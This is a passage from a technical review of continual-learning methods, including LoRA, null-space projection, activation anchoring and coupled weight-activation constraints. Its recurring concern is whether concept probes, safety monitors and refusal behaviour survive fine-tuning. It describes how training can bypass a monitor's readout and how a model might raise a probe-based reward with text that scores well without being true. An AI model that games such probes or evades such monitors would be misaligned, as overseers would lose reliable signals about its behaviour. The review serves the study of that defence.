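Jo and Kim (2025), in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, trained CLIP on 11 image-recognition tasks in sequence. They measured its accuracy on tasks it had not yet trained on, which shows how much of its original general ability it retained. They also measured its average accuracy on all 11 tasks at the end, which reflects both acquisition and retention:

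| Method | Tasks not yet trained (%) | All tasks at the end (%) | Stored data | Peak GPU memory | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 44.6 | 77.3 | none | 14.6 GB | 12.8 |
| LoRA | 63.9 | 79.9 | none | 6.7 GB | 1.2 |
| InfLoRA | 66.2 | 83.6 | 9 MB | 6.6 GB | 4.3 |
| NuSA-CL | 68.6 | 82.8 | none | 6.6 GB | 1.2 |

The original model scored 69.4 percent on the tasks not yet used for training. InfLoRA is LoRA with updates orthogonal to stored directions from earlier tasks. It beat ordinary LoRA on both measures and needed only 9 megabytes of storage, but training took over three times as long.

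NuSA-CL, Jo and Kim's own method, did about as well without storing anything. It confines each update to the null space of the weights rather than that of the inputs, meaning directions in which the existing weight matrix has little effect. Jo and Kim acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee what the network will compute on old inputs. It could even harm a single concept. If the concept unit in the two-unit network multiplied x₁ by only 0.1, the method would favor that weight for new learning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) restricts the updates of language models in a similar way and reports that this nearly eliminates forgetting in large models. Like NuSA-CL, it protects general ability rather than a chosen score.

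Peng and colleagues used null-space projection on the inputs to CLIP's feed-forward layers, training on the same 11 tasks in a different order. With projection alone, final average accuracy was 86.5 percent, close to the 89.2 percent of models fine-tuned separately for each task. The stored matrices took 462 megabytes, regardless of the number of tasks. Training used 10.8 gigabytes of GPU memory and took 0.63 seconds per step, compared with 34.0 gigabytes and 2.37 seconds for GIFT, an earlier method that trains the whole model.

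Results on language models are less encouraging. Meng (2026), in *Beyond Retention*, trained Qwen-1.5B on four tasks in sequence and compared projection with replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. These are the scores after the fourth task:

| Method | Judging stance | Summarising meetings | Writing code | Science questions (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.0 | 29.7 | 10.5 | 73.0 |
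| Replay | 76.0 | 33.8 | 8.4 | 67.0 |
| Projection | 61.0 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 |

Meng concludes that projection preserves fragile abilities such as coding, whereas replay damages them. But the model did just as well at coding with no protection as it did with projection, and slightly better on the other two old tasks. Projection gave no clear benefit, though it didn't interfere with new learning. Two of Meng's design choices may have weakened the protection. The method estimates the protected directions from gradients of the loss, which Farajtabar and colleagues warn can be close to zero on examples the model already handles well. It also passes the projected gradients to a version of Adam, which can turn them back towards the protected directions.

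*Brainstacks* (2026) trained TinyLlama on chat, then code, then mathematics. During mathematics training, the model's loss on chat rose by 0.30 with projection and by 0.33 without it, so projection prevented less than a tenth of the increase.

### Inputs that nobody stored

Peng and colleagues' results also show that protection fails for inputs it does not cover. With projection alone, accuracy on tasks not yet trained fell from 65.4 to 61.3 percent. CLIP's original training data were unavailable, so they could not protect the directions those data occupied. Adding a penalty that tied the model to its original behaviour on 1,000 reference images restored accuracy to 65.2 percent.

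For a monitor, the stored inputs must include some where the concept is absent. In the two-unit network, training with only p protected raises the score on (0, 1) from 0 to 0.5. Adding (0, 1) to the protected inputs for the first row would keep the score constant on every input, but it would also freeze the row completely because no free direction would remain. In a single layer, a protected row can no longer learn along any direction that the protected inputs cover.

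Deeper networks are harder to protect. In the first layer, protecting two inputs also protects any weighted sum of them. After a non-linear function, the activations for that sum may no longer be a weighted sum of the stored activations, so updates to later layers can change their outputs for it. Even a prompt that combines two protected prompts may therefore not be protected.

Exact projection at every layer also prevents a bypass on the stored inputs, because the network's outputs on those inputs cannot change. Training can still create a bypass on other inputs. If developers constrain only the layers up to the one that represents the concept, later layers can learn to ignore the concept's score even on the stored inputs.

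A large gain in capability would not by itself break exact protection on the stored inputs. But a more capable model is likely to handle kinds of input that its developers never stored, and to represent familiar concepts in new contexts. Developers can store those inputs as they appear, though this leaves fewer directions free for learning. They must do so before further training changes the model's score on them. Projection would then preserve the model's current score, even if it is wrong.

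## Low-rank adapters over an unchanged original

Penalties and projections limit how training changes a model's original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small addition, called an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA* so that developers could adapt one large language model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each.

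For a layer with weights W, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + BAx

If the layer has k inputs and d outputs, A is a table of r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns these into d numbers that are added to the output. The rank r is small. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter adds nothing at first. Training changes only A and B. Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.

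A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

### What removing the adapter restores

LoRA leaves the original model's stored weights unchanged, but the adapted model may still represent a concept differently.

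In the two-unit network, let A be (1, 1) and let B start at (0, 0). One training step on q, at a rate of 0.125, sets both entries of B to 0.25. The product BA is a table with 0.25 in every entry, which is exactly the change that the unprotected step made to W. The output on q is 3, as the developers wanted, but the score on p rises to 1.25. Removing the adapter returns the score to 1 but also returns the output on q to 2, so the developers can't have both the old score and the new ability in the same run of the network.

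The same damage can occur beyond this example because the gradient from any single input has rank one, so even a rank-one adapter can make the harmful change. The rank limits how many directions an adapter can use, but not how far it can move an activation along each one. An adapter has no effect on an input x if Ax = 0. Null-space adapters ensure this for inputs that developers have chosen, but ordinary LoRA does not. Adapters in earlier layers also cause input drift in later ones. Duan's probes went stale after light fine-tuning even though the original weights were still intact.

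Developers often add BA to W before deployment so that the adapter doesn't slow the model down. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W. Rounding can leave small errors, so keeping a saved copy of W is safer when the exact original is needed.

### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known evidence on how much an adapted model forgets comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions with answers. Acquisition is the best score on new coding or maths problems, and retention is the average on three tests of common sense and school science after long training. All figures are percentages, and the adapters have rank 256 unless marked:

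| Training data | Acquisition, full training | Acquisition, LoRA | Retention, full training | Retention, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA retained clearly more than full training did after training on code, but hardly more after training on mathematics. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. At rank 16, the model reached only 35.8 percent on code after four passes through the questions. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full training had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which may explain why small adapters fell behind.

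Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports experiments in which LoRA learned as well as full training only when every layer had adapters, especially the feed-forward layers, and the adapters had enough capacity for the information in the training data. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full training, and in some cases it did worse with large batches.

The capacity condition fits the table. Thinking Machines cites rough estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per weight and that memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for a model of this size has around 0.7 billion weights, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. That is far too little for the 20 billion tokens of raw text that Biderman and colleagues used, but enough for their maths questions, which total about 0.1 billion tokens.

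Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, because each attempt at a problem yields only about one bit of information, such as whether the answer was right. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million weights, and training it worked as well as training all the model's weights. An adapter's size is a poor measure of how much the model has changed, because even a rank-1 adapter can make a model noticeably more capable.

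### New directions in the adapted weights

An adapter can change the structure of a weight matrix more than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into separate directions, each with a strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely matched those of the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of the strongest resembled none of the original ones. The researchers call these intruder dimensions.

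In RoBERTa, a small language model, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting across training runs. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. To test whether these new directions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing them to 30 percent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

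LoRA usually forgot less than full training in these experiments, even when both learned the new task equally well. But it forgot more at high learning rates. It also forgot more when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. They fitted a new readout for each task before testing it, so the loss came from the representation becoming less useful for the old tasks, not from mismatched readouts.

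This is a reason to keep adapters separate and load them one at a time, though that doesn't work for a model that needs all its new abilities at once. Merging also makes the original harder to restore, since developers must have kept either every adapter or the initial weights.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT, a similar model. Average forgetting over a sequence of tasks was 19.9 percent with full training and 0.6 percent with LoRA. But full training ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5 percent compared with 59.5 percent for LoRA, because it had learned more initially.

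### Adapters compared with a lower learning rate

If LoRA forgets less because it changes the model less, training all the weights more gently might do just as well. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested this on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, trying many learning rates and saving models at several points in each run. When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, they found, for every LoRA model, a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

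The result is compatible with Biderman and colleagues' findings, which Liu and colleagues reproduced. Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate that taught each model the most, and at that rate full training forgets more than adapter training. Lowering the rate makes full training both learn and forget less.

LoRA may also fail to protect old abilities at all. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model trained with a rank-8 adapter lost more of its coding ability than one that was fully fine-tuned. Plain LoRA is still a reasonable choice among adapters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six kinds of adapter and found that LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

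Developers can improve on plain LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added an importance-weighted penalty to the adapter, much like EWC, and kept about 4 percentage points more of the original ability. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, instead encouraged each adapter to spread its change over more of the available directions. Their adapted models predicted Wikipedia text better than models adapted with plain LoRA at every rank of 16 or more.

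### Why reinforcement learning disturbs old abilities less

The kind of training may matter more than where developers put the new weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised training on worked examples. Among models that performed equally well on the new tasks, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their old ability.

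Their explanation relies on most tasks having many correct answers. Suppose a model answers a sum with "12" half the time, "twelve" 30 percent of the time and something wrong 20 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer strengthens the right answers the model already gives, so the model tends towards 62.5 percent "12" and 37.5 percent "twelve". Supervised training on examples that all say "twelve" pushes the model to say "twelve" every time. Both resulting models are always right, but the second has moved further from the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is 0.22 for the first and 1.20 for the second.

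Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. In a small image classifier, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, though they measured it in the opposite direction from the proof. In language models it accounted for 71 percent. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58 percent in the classifier, even when weighted by Fisher information. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

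*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports part of this account with a simple mathematical model in which supervised training on correct examples causes forgetting because it also teaches the style of those examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how each model's internal activations arranged random Wikipedia paragraphs relative to one another. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, where 1 means an identical arrangement. However, this measure ignores rotations, so it can't show that a stored readout still works. If the two hidden units of the small network swapped roles, the similarity would be 1, but the score on p would fall from 1 to 0.

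Supervised training may cause less forgetting than its reputation suggests. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated two later comparisons in which it had caused severe forgetting. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new accuracy by 1 point but preserved 9 more points of old ability. In the other comparison, a gentler setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. This fits Liu and colleagues' result for adapters. But Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied the learning rate and batch size, so poor tuning may not account for all of the gap they found.

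KL divergence also doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found that reinforcement learning changed a model's outputs more than supervised training did, yet preserved more of the attention heads in a circuit of the original model (72.5 percent compared with 59.0 percent). That study measured divergence on old tasks, so it doesn't directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' claim about divergence on new ones. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of drift and found two models that had drifted almost equally. The model trained on fixed examples kept 83 percent of its old performance, while the model trained on a teacher's feedback on its own attempts kept 95 percent.

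### Reading the concept from the untouched original

Since the original weights don't change, developers can read the concept from them while the adapted model changes. They run the network on a text with the adapter off to get the concept score, which stays the same for that text however the adapter changes. They run it with the adapter on to get the new behaviour.

A developer can also test for drift directly by switching the adapter off and on. In the two-unit network, the score on p is 1 without the adapter and 1.25 with it, so the readout no longer fits. The test also produces pairs of old and new activations, the kind of data Dingeto used to repair stale probes.

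The extra computation during training is moderate. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, ordinary training takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² each for computing the outputs, passing the errors back and finding the gradient for W. LoRA avoids almost all of the gradient step, so Thinking Machines estimates that it takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full training. Scoring every token with the original adds one more forward pass, or N², bringing the total back to about 3N². With LoRA, the two versions share one set of weights in memory, so developers don't have to store a second model.

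Prasad and colleagues show that probes running on a frozen original model can provide a cheap and useful training signal. With rewards from these probes, Gemma-3-12B learned to correct or retract its own false claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same attempts with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

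The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent, with little change on standard benchmarks. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserted corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and used the reward probes to choose among them.

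Reading the reward from a frozen original also means that the model in training can raise it only by writing different text. If the reward came from the model in training, that model could raise it by changing its own activations, as the two-unit network does when the first row of W grows. Even with a frozen original, the model might find text that scores well without being true. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that this had undermined their training, but they acknowledge that it might with more optimisation.

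The main limit is that the original model processes new text using only its old knowledge. Suppose developers train the adapted model on recent research, and it corrects an outdated claim. The original was not trained on the new finding, so a probe reading its features may mark the correction as false. Further training with the probe's score as the reward would then teach the adapted model to repeat the outdated claim. Prasad and colleagues suggest passing cases to a more expensive checker when the probe's confidence is low. This does not catch errors the probe makes with high confidence, which can happen on material unlike anything it was fitted on.

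Developers could periodically replace the frozen original with a newer model, but they would then have to fit new probes. For a goal concept, the only labels available for fitting may be the old model's scores, which are least reliable on the new cases that made the replacement necessary.

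## Holding named concepts at their old activations

The methods so far restrict the weights or the updates to them, and the concept score stays fixed only as a consequence. Developers can instead add a term to the training loss that penalises changes in the score itself:

L = L_new + (μ/2) × average of (s(x) − s₀(x))²

Here s₀(x) is the old network's score for input x, s(x) is the current score, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The average runs over a chosen set of anchoring inputs. This technique is called activation anchoring.

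In the two-unit network, anchoring the score on p alone gives the same result as the weight penalty, with final scores of 1 on p and 4/3 on q. Anchoring the scores on both p and q returns the first row to (1, 0), the same result as freezing it.

The two methods give different results when the score isn't a simple sum of weights. A weight penalty estimates the change in the score from gradients at the old weights, while an anchor measures the change directly. For example, when both weights in the score w₁ × w₂ rose from 1 to 2, the diagonal weight penalty was 2, but an anchor would measure the true squared change of 9. The anchor's measurement stays accurate however far the weights move, and it includes any input drift from earlier layers. But developers must run the network on the anchoring inputs throughout training, whereas a weight penalty needs them only once.

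### From whole outputs to single concepts

Anchoring grew out of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) recorded the old network's outputs on every image of a new task, then trained the network to keep giving those outputs while it learned the new task through a new set of outputs. This needs no old images, but *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that new images may be a poor sample of the old tasks, so the method helps when the new images resemble the old ones.

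A concept inside the network can change even when the outputs are matched. If the hidden values on q went from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), the output would still be 2, but the concept score would halve. Some later methods therefore match internal activations. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a robot model that trains alongside a frozen copy of its vision-language backbone. Both process the same images and text, and the loss penalises the squared difference between their activations at every decoder layer. This penalty applies to all features in those activations, including ones that the new task may need to change.

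A sparse autoencoder lets a trainer be more selective. Its encoder gives each feature a readout r and a bias b, and the feature's score is r·h + b, or zero if that is negative. Its decoder gives each feature a direction to add to the reconstructed activation. If the trainer freezes the autoencoder, the readouts stay the same while the network changes, so the loss can hold some features and leave others free.

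*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how selective such protection is in a language model. Protecting the weights that mattered to one task restricted the features of other tasks 91 to 96 percent as strongly as those of the protected task. Protecting autoencoder features instead reduced this to 43 to 61 percent, which is clearly better but still far from isolating one task's concepts.

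### Concept-Guided Retention

*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) introduced Concept-Guided Retention (CGR), which adds two penalties to the training of an adapter such as LoRA. CGR first runs the new task's training inputs through the original model and a frozen sparse autoencoder, then selects two non-overlapping sets of features.

The task set contains the features that most affect the new task. CGR estimates how much the task's loss depends on each feature by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. The retention set contains the 128 other features with the highest average activation on the same inputs. Kowsar and colleagues reason that an adapter writes along directions that its training inputs activate, so general-purpose features often active on those inputs are most at risk.

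The confine term applies to the weights. It penalises the squared size of (I − UUᵀ)BA, the part of the adapter's update that writes outside the decoder directions of the task set. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The anchor term applies to the activations and penalises the average squared change in the scores of the retention set.

Kowsar and colleagues prove that confining the update does not by itself limit how far the retained concepts drift. Suppose an adapter may write only along a task direction u, and a retained concept has readout r. Adding tu to the activation changes the concept score by t(r·u) while the concept stays active. Unless r and u are perpendicular, the score can move without limit as t grows. Because an autoencoder has more features than the activation has dimensions, many of its feature directions cannot be perpendicular to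 each other.

In the two-unit network, let the permitted direction be (0.6, 0.8). To raise the output on q from 2 to 3, the adapter must add about 0.71 times this direction. The concept score on q then rises from 1 to 1.43, although the update lies inside the permitted subspace.

The proof assumes that only the last layer before the autoencoder trains. One counterexample in this setting is enough to show that confinement does not provide a general guarantee. The proposition also gives an upper limit on drift, but this limit does not apply to a real adapter, because earlier layers train too and cause input drift.

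### Results on images and text

Kowsar and colleagues trained CLIP on ten image-recognition tasks, one at a time, and measured retention as its accuracy on four other image collections. The original model scored 82.6 percent, compared with an average of 74.1 percent after ordinary LoRA training and 80.2 percent with CGR. Average accuracy on the new tasks rose slightly with CGR, from 76.3 to 77.1 percent. CGR improved retention in all 60 combinations of six adapter types and ten tasks. But it lowered accuracy on some tasks unlike ordinary photographs of objects, such as house numbers, where adding it to LoRA reduced accuracy from 89.4 to 85.8 percent.

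They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and tested how much general knowledge it retained. The original model scored 61.5 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Training with LoRA alone lowered the score to 27.6 percent, while adding CGR kept it at 43.5 percent, preventing nearly half of the loss. Another model graded the trained model's answers to instructions at 5.8 out of 10 with LoRA alone and 6.2 with CGR. With a different adapter, AdaptFormer, CGR raised the TriviaQA score from 38.1 to 59.4 percent but lowered the grade from 5.0 to 4.4.

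To separate the two terms, they trained CLIP to tell apart types of aircraft and species of birds. Retention here is accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the original model scored 78.2 percent:

| Added to LoRA | Aircraft accuracy (%) | Retention (%) | Bird accuracy (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3 | 53.1 | 74.6 | 59.5 |
| Confine term | 59.8 | 66.3 | 75.6 | 66.9 |
| Anchor term | 59.2 | 66.2 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
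| Both terms | 60.1 | 72.0 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| Hard projection | 57.5 | 43.8 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Hard projection and anchor term | 58.4 | 63.8 | 75.2 | 69.4 |

Hard projection, which removes every part of the update outside the task directions, did worse than no protection on both learning and retention. The proposition suggests that this may be because an adapter that has to learn through a few directions writes more strongly along them, which moves any concept that overlaps with them. The gentler confine term did as well as the anchor term on aircraft, so a weight constraint can help a good deal, although it offers no guarantee.

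The retained features seem to carry the old ability. When Kowsar and colleagues deleted them from the trained models, accuracy on the old kinds of image fell by about 10 percentage points. Deleting the same number of other, randomly chosen active features made almost no difference.

### How many concepts to hold

Anchoring 128 selected features retained more than anchoring all of them. With the aircraft task, retention was 72.0 percent with the selected features, 69.2 percent with 128 random ones and 66.4 percent with every feature outside the task set. Matching the whole activation without an autoencoder gave 64.8 percent.

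Anchoring every feature, including the task set, also lowered accuracy on the new task, as one would expect when the penalty discourages changes the task needs. Anchoring every feature except the task set hardly hurt new learning. Accuracy was 60.0 percent on aircraft, against 60.1 for the selected set, and 75.9 percent on birds, against 76.4.

The lower retention seems to come from averaging over thousands of features, which constrains each one only weakly. When Kowsar and colleagues anchored all the active features but weighted each by its usual activation, retention recovered to 73.0 percent. On Llama, the choice of features barely mattered, with TriviaQA scores of 43.5 percent for the selected features and 43.4 percent for random ones.

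Protecting a single concept avoids dilution, because the whole penalty can act on it. However, CGR favours features that are often active on the new task's inputs. If the new task is recognising aircraft, it would pass over a feature that indicates a user is planning an attack. Adding that feature by hand would achieve little, because its score on aircraft photographs is zero before and after training, so the anchor has no change to penalise. Anchoring the 128 least active features gave 64.8 percent retention, no better than using the confine term alone.

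A score of zero also causes problems on stored inputs. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores examples from each task and preserves the strength of only the features that were active on them, which leaves inactive features available for new tasks. However, a monitor could then start to flag a harmless stored example on which its feature used to be inactive. Ning and colleagues avoid this in one version of their method by anchoring the value of r·h + b before the cut-off at zero is applied, so the penalty also restrains inactive features that are close to becoming active.

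### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, wanted models to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. (They are a different team from the Peng and colleagues who trained CLIP with null-space projection.) Their method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), is based on an argument about how one layer's output drifts.

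The layer computes y = f(Wh), where f is a non-linear function. If training changes the weights by ΔW and the layer's input by Δh, the output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term in the brackets comes from the old weights acting on a changed input, which is input drift. The second comes from changed weights acting on the old input. Peng and colleagues conclude that a method has to limit both, since limiting one leaves the other free.

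This first-order argument leaves out the product ΔWΔh, which is negligible when the changes are small. If W₀ and h₀ are both 1 and each rises by 0.1, Wh rises by 0.21 and the formula gives 0.20. If each rises by 1, Wh rises by 3 and the formula gives 2. The limit on total drift that Peng and colleagues derive therefore fails once training has changed the model enough.

The argument also wrongly treats Δh as a separate source of drift, since on a given prompt a layer's input changes only because weights in earlier layers have changed. Exact projection at every layer would keep both terms at zero on the stored prompts without any activation penalty. The argument does show that constraining the weights in only some places is not enough. This applies to CWAC's own weight constraint, which covers only the final step of the feed-forward blocks in the intermediate layers.

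The CWAC paper correctly points out that, with anchoring alone, changed weights can have any effect on prompts outside the reference set. But CWAC derives both of its constraints from listed harmful prompts, so combining them reduces the problem without removing it.

Peng and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70 percent of them from harmful prompts that the model refused, and picked the 100 features most closely tied to safety. Each fine-tuning step also runs a batch of harmful prompts and penalises any change in those features. Null-space projection keeps the weight updates away from the main directions of the inputs that harmful prompts produce. Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours, and the constraints slowed fine-tuning by less than 10 percent.

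They fine-tuned four models on judging sentiment, sorting news and solving school maths problems, then counted unsafe answers to malicious prompts the models had not seen. CWAC lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 52.5 to 10.8 percent for Llama-2-7B, from 66.0 to 9.8 percent for Llama-3-8B, from 64.5 to 24.2 percent for Mistral-7B and from 42.2 to 10.1 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on the new tasks changed by less than one percentage point in each case.

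A further set of runs tested each constraint alone. These are the percentages of unsafe answers, averaged over the three tasks:

| Model | No constraint | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The averages here come from the individual task scores, because the paper's printed average for Llama-2-7B with weights only, 17.8, does not match those scores.

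Peng and colleagues conclude that the best results require both constraints. Their results support this for Llama-3 and Gemma, but the second constraint added little for Llama-2, and Mistral was safer with the weight constraint alone. For every model, using both constraints also gave the highest average accuracy on the new tasks, even higher than training with no constraint. Constraints only limit what training can change, so some other effect, such as less overfitting, probably contributed.

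CWAC's protection weakened at higher learning rates, as one would expect from an argument that holds only for small changes. As the learning rate increased, unsafe answers rose from 35 to 68 percent with CWAC and from 53 to 80 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding more harmful examples to the training data had a similar effect. Llama-2-7B with CWAC gave unsafe answers 10.5 percent of the time when harmful examples made up 5 percent of the sentiment training data, and 30.8 percent of the time when they made up half. The tests covered mainly explicit harmful requests. A model can also stop refusing even if its representation of harm or refusal survives.

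### Choosing the direction before training

All these methods start from a concept the network has already learned, wherever training put it. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead chose a direction for a concept in advance and trained the network to use it.

The networks were tiny, and each one compressed a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstructed the colour from them. The network rescaled these numbers to form a vector z of length 1. For examples labelled "red", the loss included 1 − z·v, where v is the chosen direction, (1, 0, 0, 0). This term is zero when z and v point in the same direction. Another term pushed the vectors for different colours apart.

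The labels were few and unreliable. Only about 83 of the roughly 96,000 samples used to train each network had the label, and even pure red received it 8 percent of the time. All 60 networks in the first experiment still developed the intended layout.

Fraser and Wielopolski then tested whether they could remove red without harming other colours. When they deleted the component along v from the activations, the error on red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network had output grey, and the other colours they measured were unaffected. Permanently zeroing the weights for that dimension raised the error by 0.33 on red but also by 0.34 on cyan, because attracting red to one end of the axis had not stopped other colours from using the same dimension.

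To reserve the dimension for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that pushed all colours away from it early in training, before the attraction to v became dominant. Zeroing the weights then raised the error on red by 0.34 and left the error on cyan unchanged. Similarity to red explained 98 percent of the variation in error, compared with 37 percent without the extra terms. These figures describe the best network from each experiment. Across all 60 networks with a reserved dimension, similarity to red explained an average of 86 percent, with considerable variation between networks.

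This shows that a few labels can determine where a concept goes, but not that the concept would stay there. The networks were not then trained on a second task, and the anchoring terms weakened towards the end of training. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed strengths that worked for these terms, so they adjusted the schedules by hand while watching the layout develop. They have not tried transformers, which they note might bypass the anchor through the residual stream.

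Their approach could still help protect the representation during later training. Developers would know the readout before training began and could keep the same anchoring term in every later round. The target would also come from human labels instead of the old network's scores, so new labels could correct mistakes that ordinary anchoring would preserve.

Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, avoid later rounds of training. They train an image encoder with concept labels as an additional target, then freeze it. The network learns new classes from labelled examples in its context, as a language model can learn from examples in its prompt. Because the encoder compares each image with these examples, its representation of the same image can shift as examples accumulate. Even a frozen network may therefore not keep a concept fixed if it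 learns from context.

### Who supplies the anchoring inputs

The easiest anchoring inputs to obtain are the new task's own, which *Learning without Forgetting* and CGR both use. In a single layer, anchoring on them can also protect the score on other inputs. With plain gradient descent, every change to a row of weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so a total change that leaves the score the same on all of those inputs must be zero. Anchoring on q alone therefore returns the first row of the two-unit network to (1, 0), which also corrects the score on p, although p never appeared in training.

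This no longer holds if an earlier layer also trains. Suppose that layer learns to pass on 1.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ instead of x₁, and the concept unit compensates by dividing by 1.2. The score on q is still 1, but the score on p has fallen to 0.92. Real networks have many layers where such offsetting changes can occur.

Ning and colleagues compared the two sources of inputs on Gemma-2 9B. One version of their method uses only the current task's inputs and restrains the features the task does not use. The other stores 200 sequences from each earlier task and restrains every feature on them. After ten biomedical tasks in a row, the first version retained 81 percent of the score each task had reached, the second retained 93 percent, and training without protection retained 75 percent. On eight more varied tasks, the figures were 93, 97 and 69 percent, respectively. The stored sequences took about 1.4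 gigabytes per task, whereas the first version kept only a 197-kilobyte list of feature weightings. The versions also restrain different features, so the inputs may not account for the whole difference in retention.

Developers who store inputs also need to keep the original target scores. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained an image classifier on ten groups of classes, saving examples and their activations after each group. When they anchored only to the latest activations, which had already drifted, final accuracy was 27.6 percent. Keeping the anchors from every stage raised it to 51.4 percent. Accuracy reached 76.0 percent only when they also trained the classifier on the stored examples' labels, because anchoring the representation does not stop the classifier above it from losing the ability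 to tell the classes apart.

Neither source covers situations missing from both the list and the new training data. Developers could extend the list automatically by running a frozen copy of the old network on every new input they collect and anchoring to its scores. But the copy's score on an unfamiliar input may be meaningless. Suppose the model learns to decode a cipher that the old copy can't. The model's concept score might then rise on harmful requests written in the cipher, as a monitor's developers would want. Anchoring to the old copy would train the model to keep that score low, so in this case the monitor would work better without an anchor.

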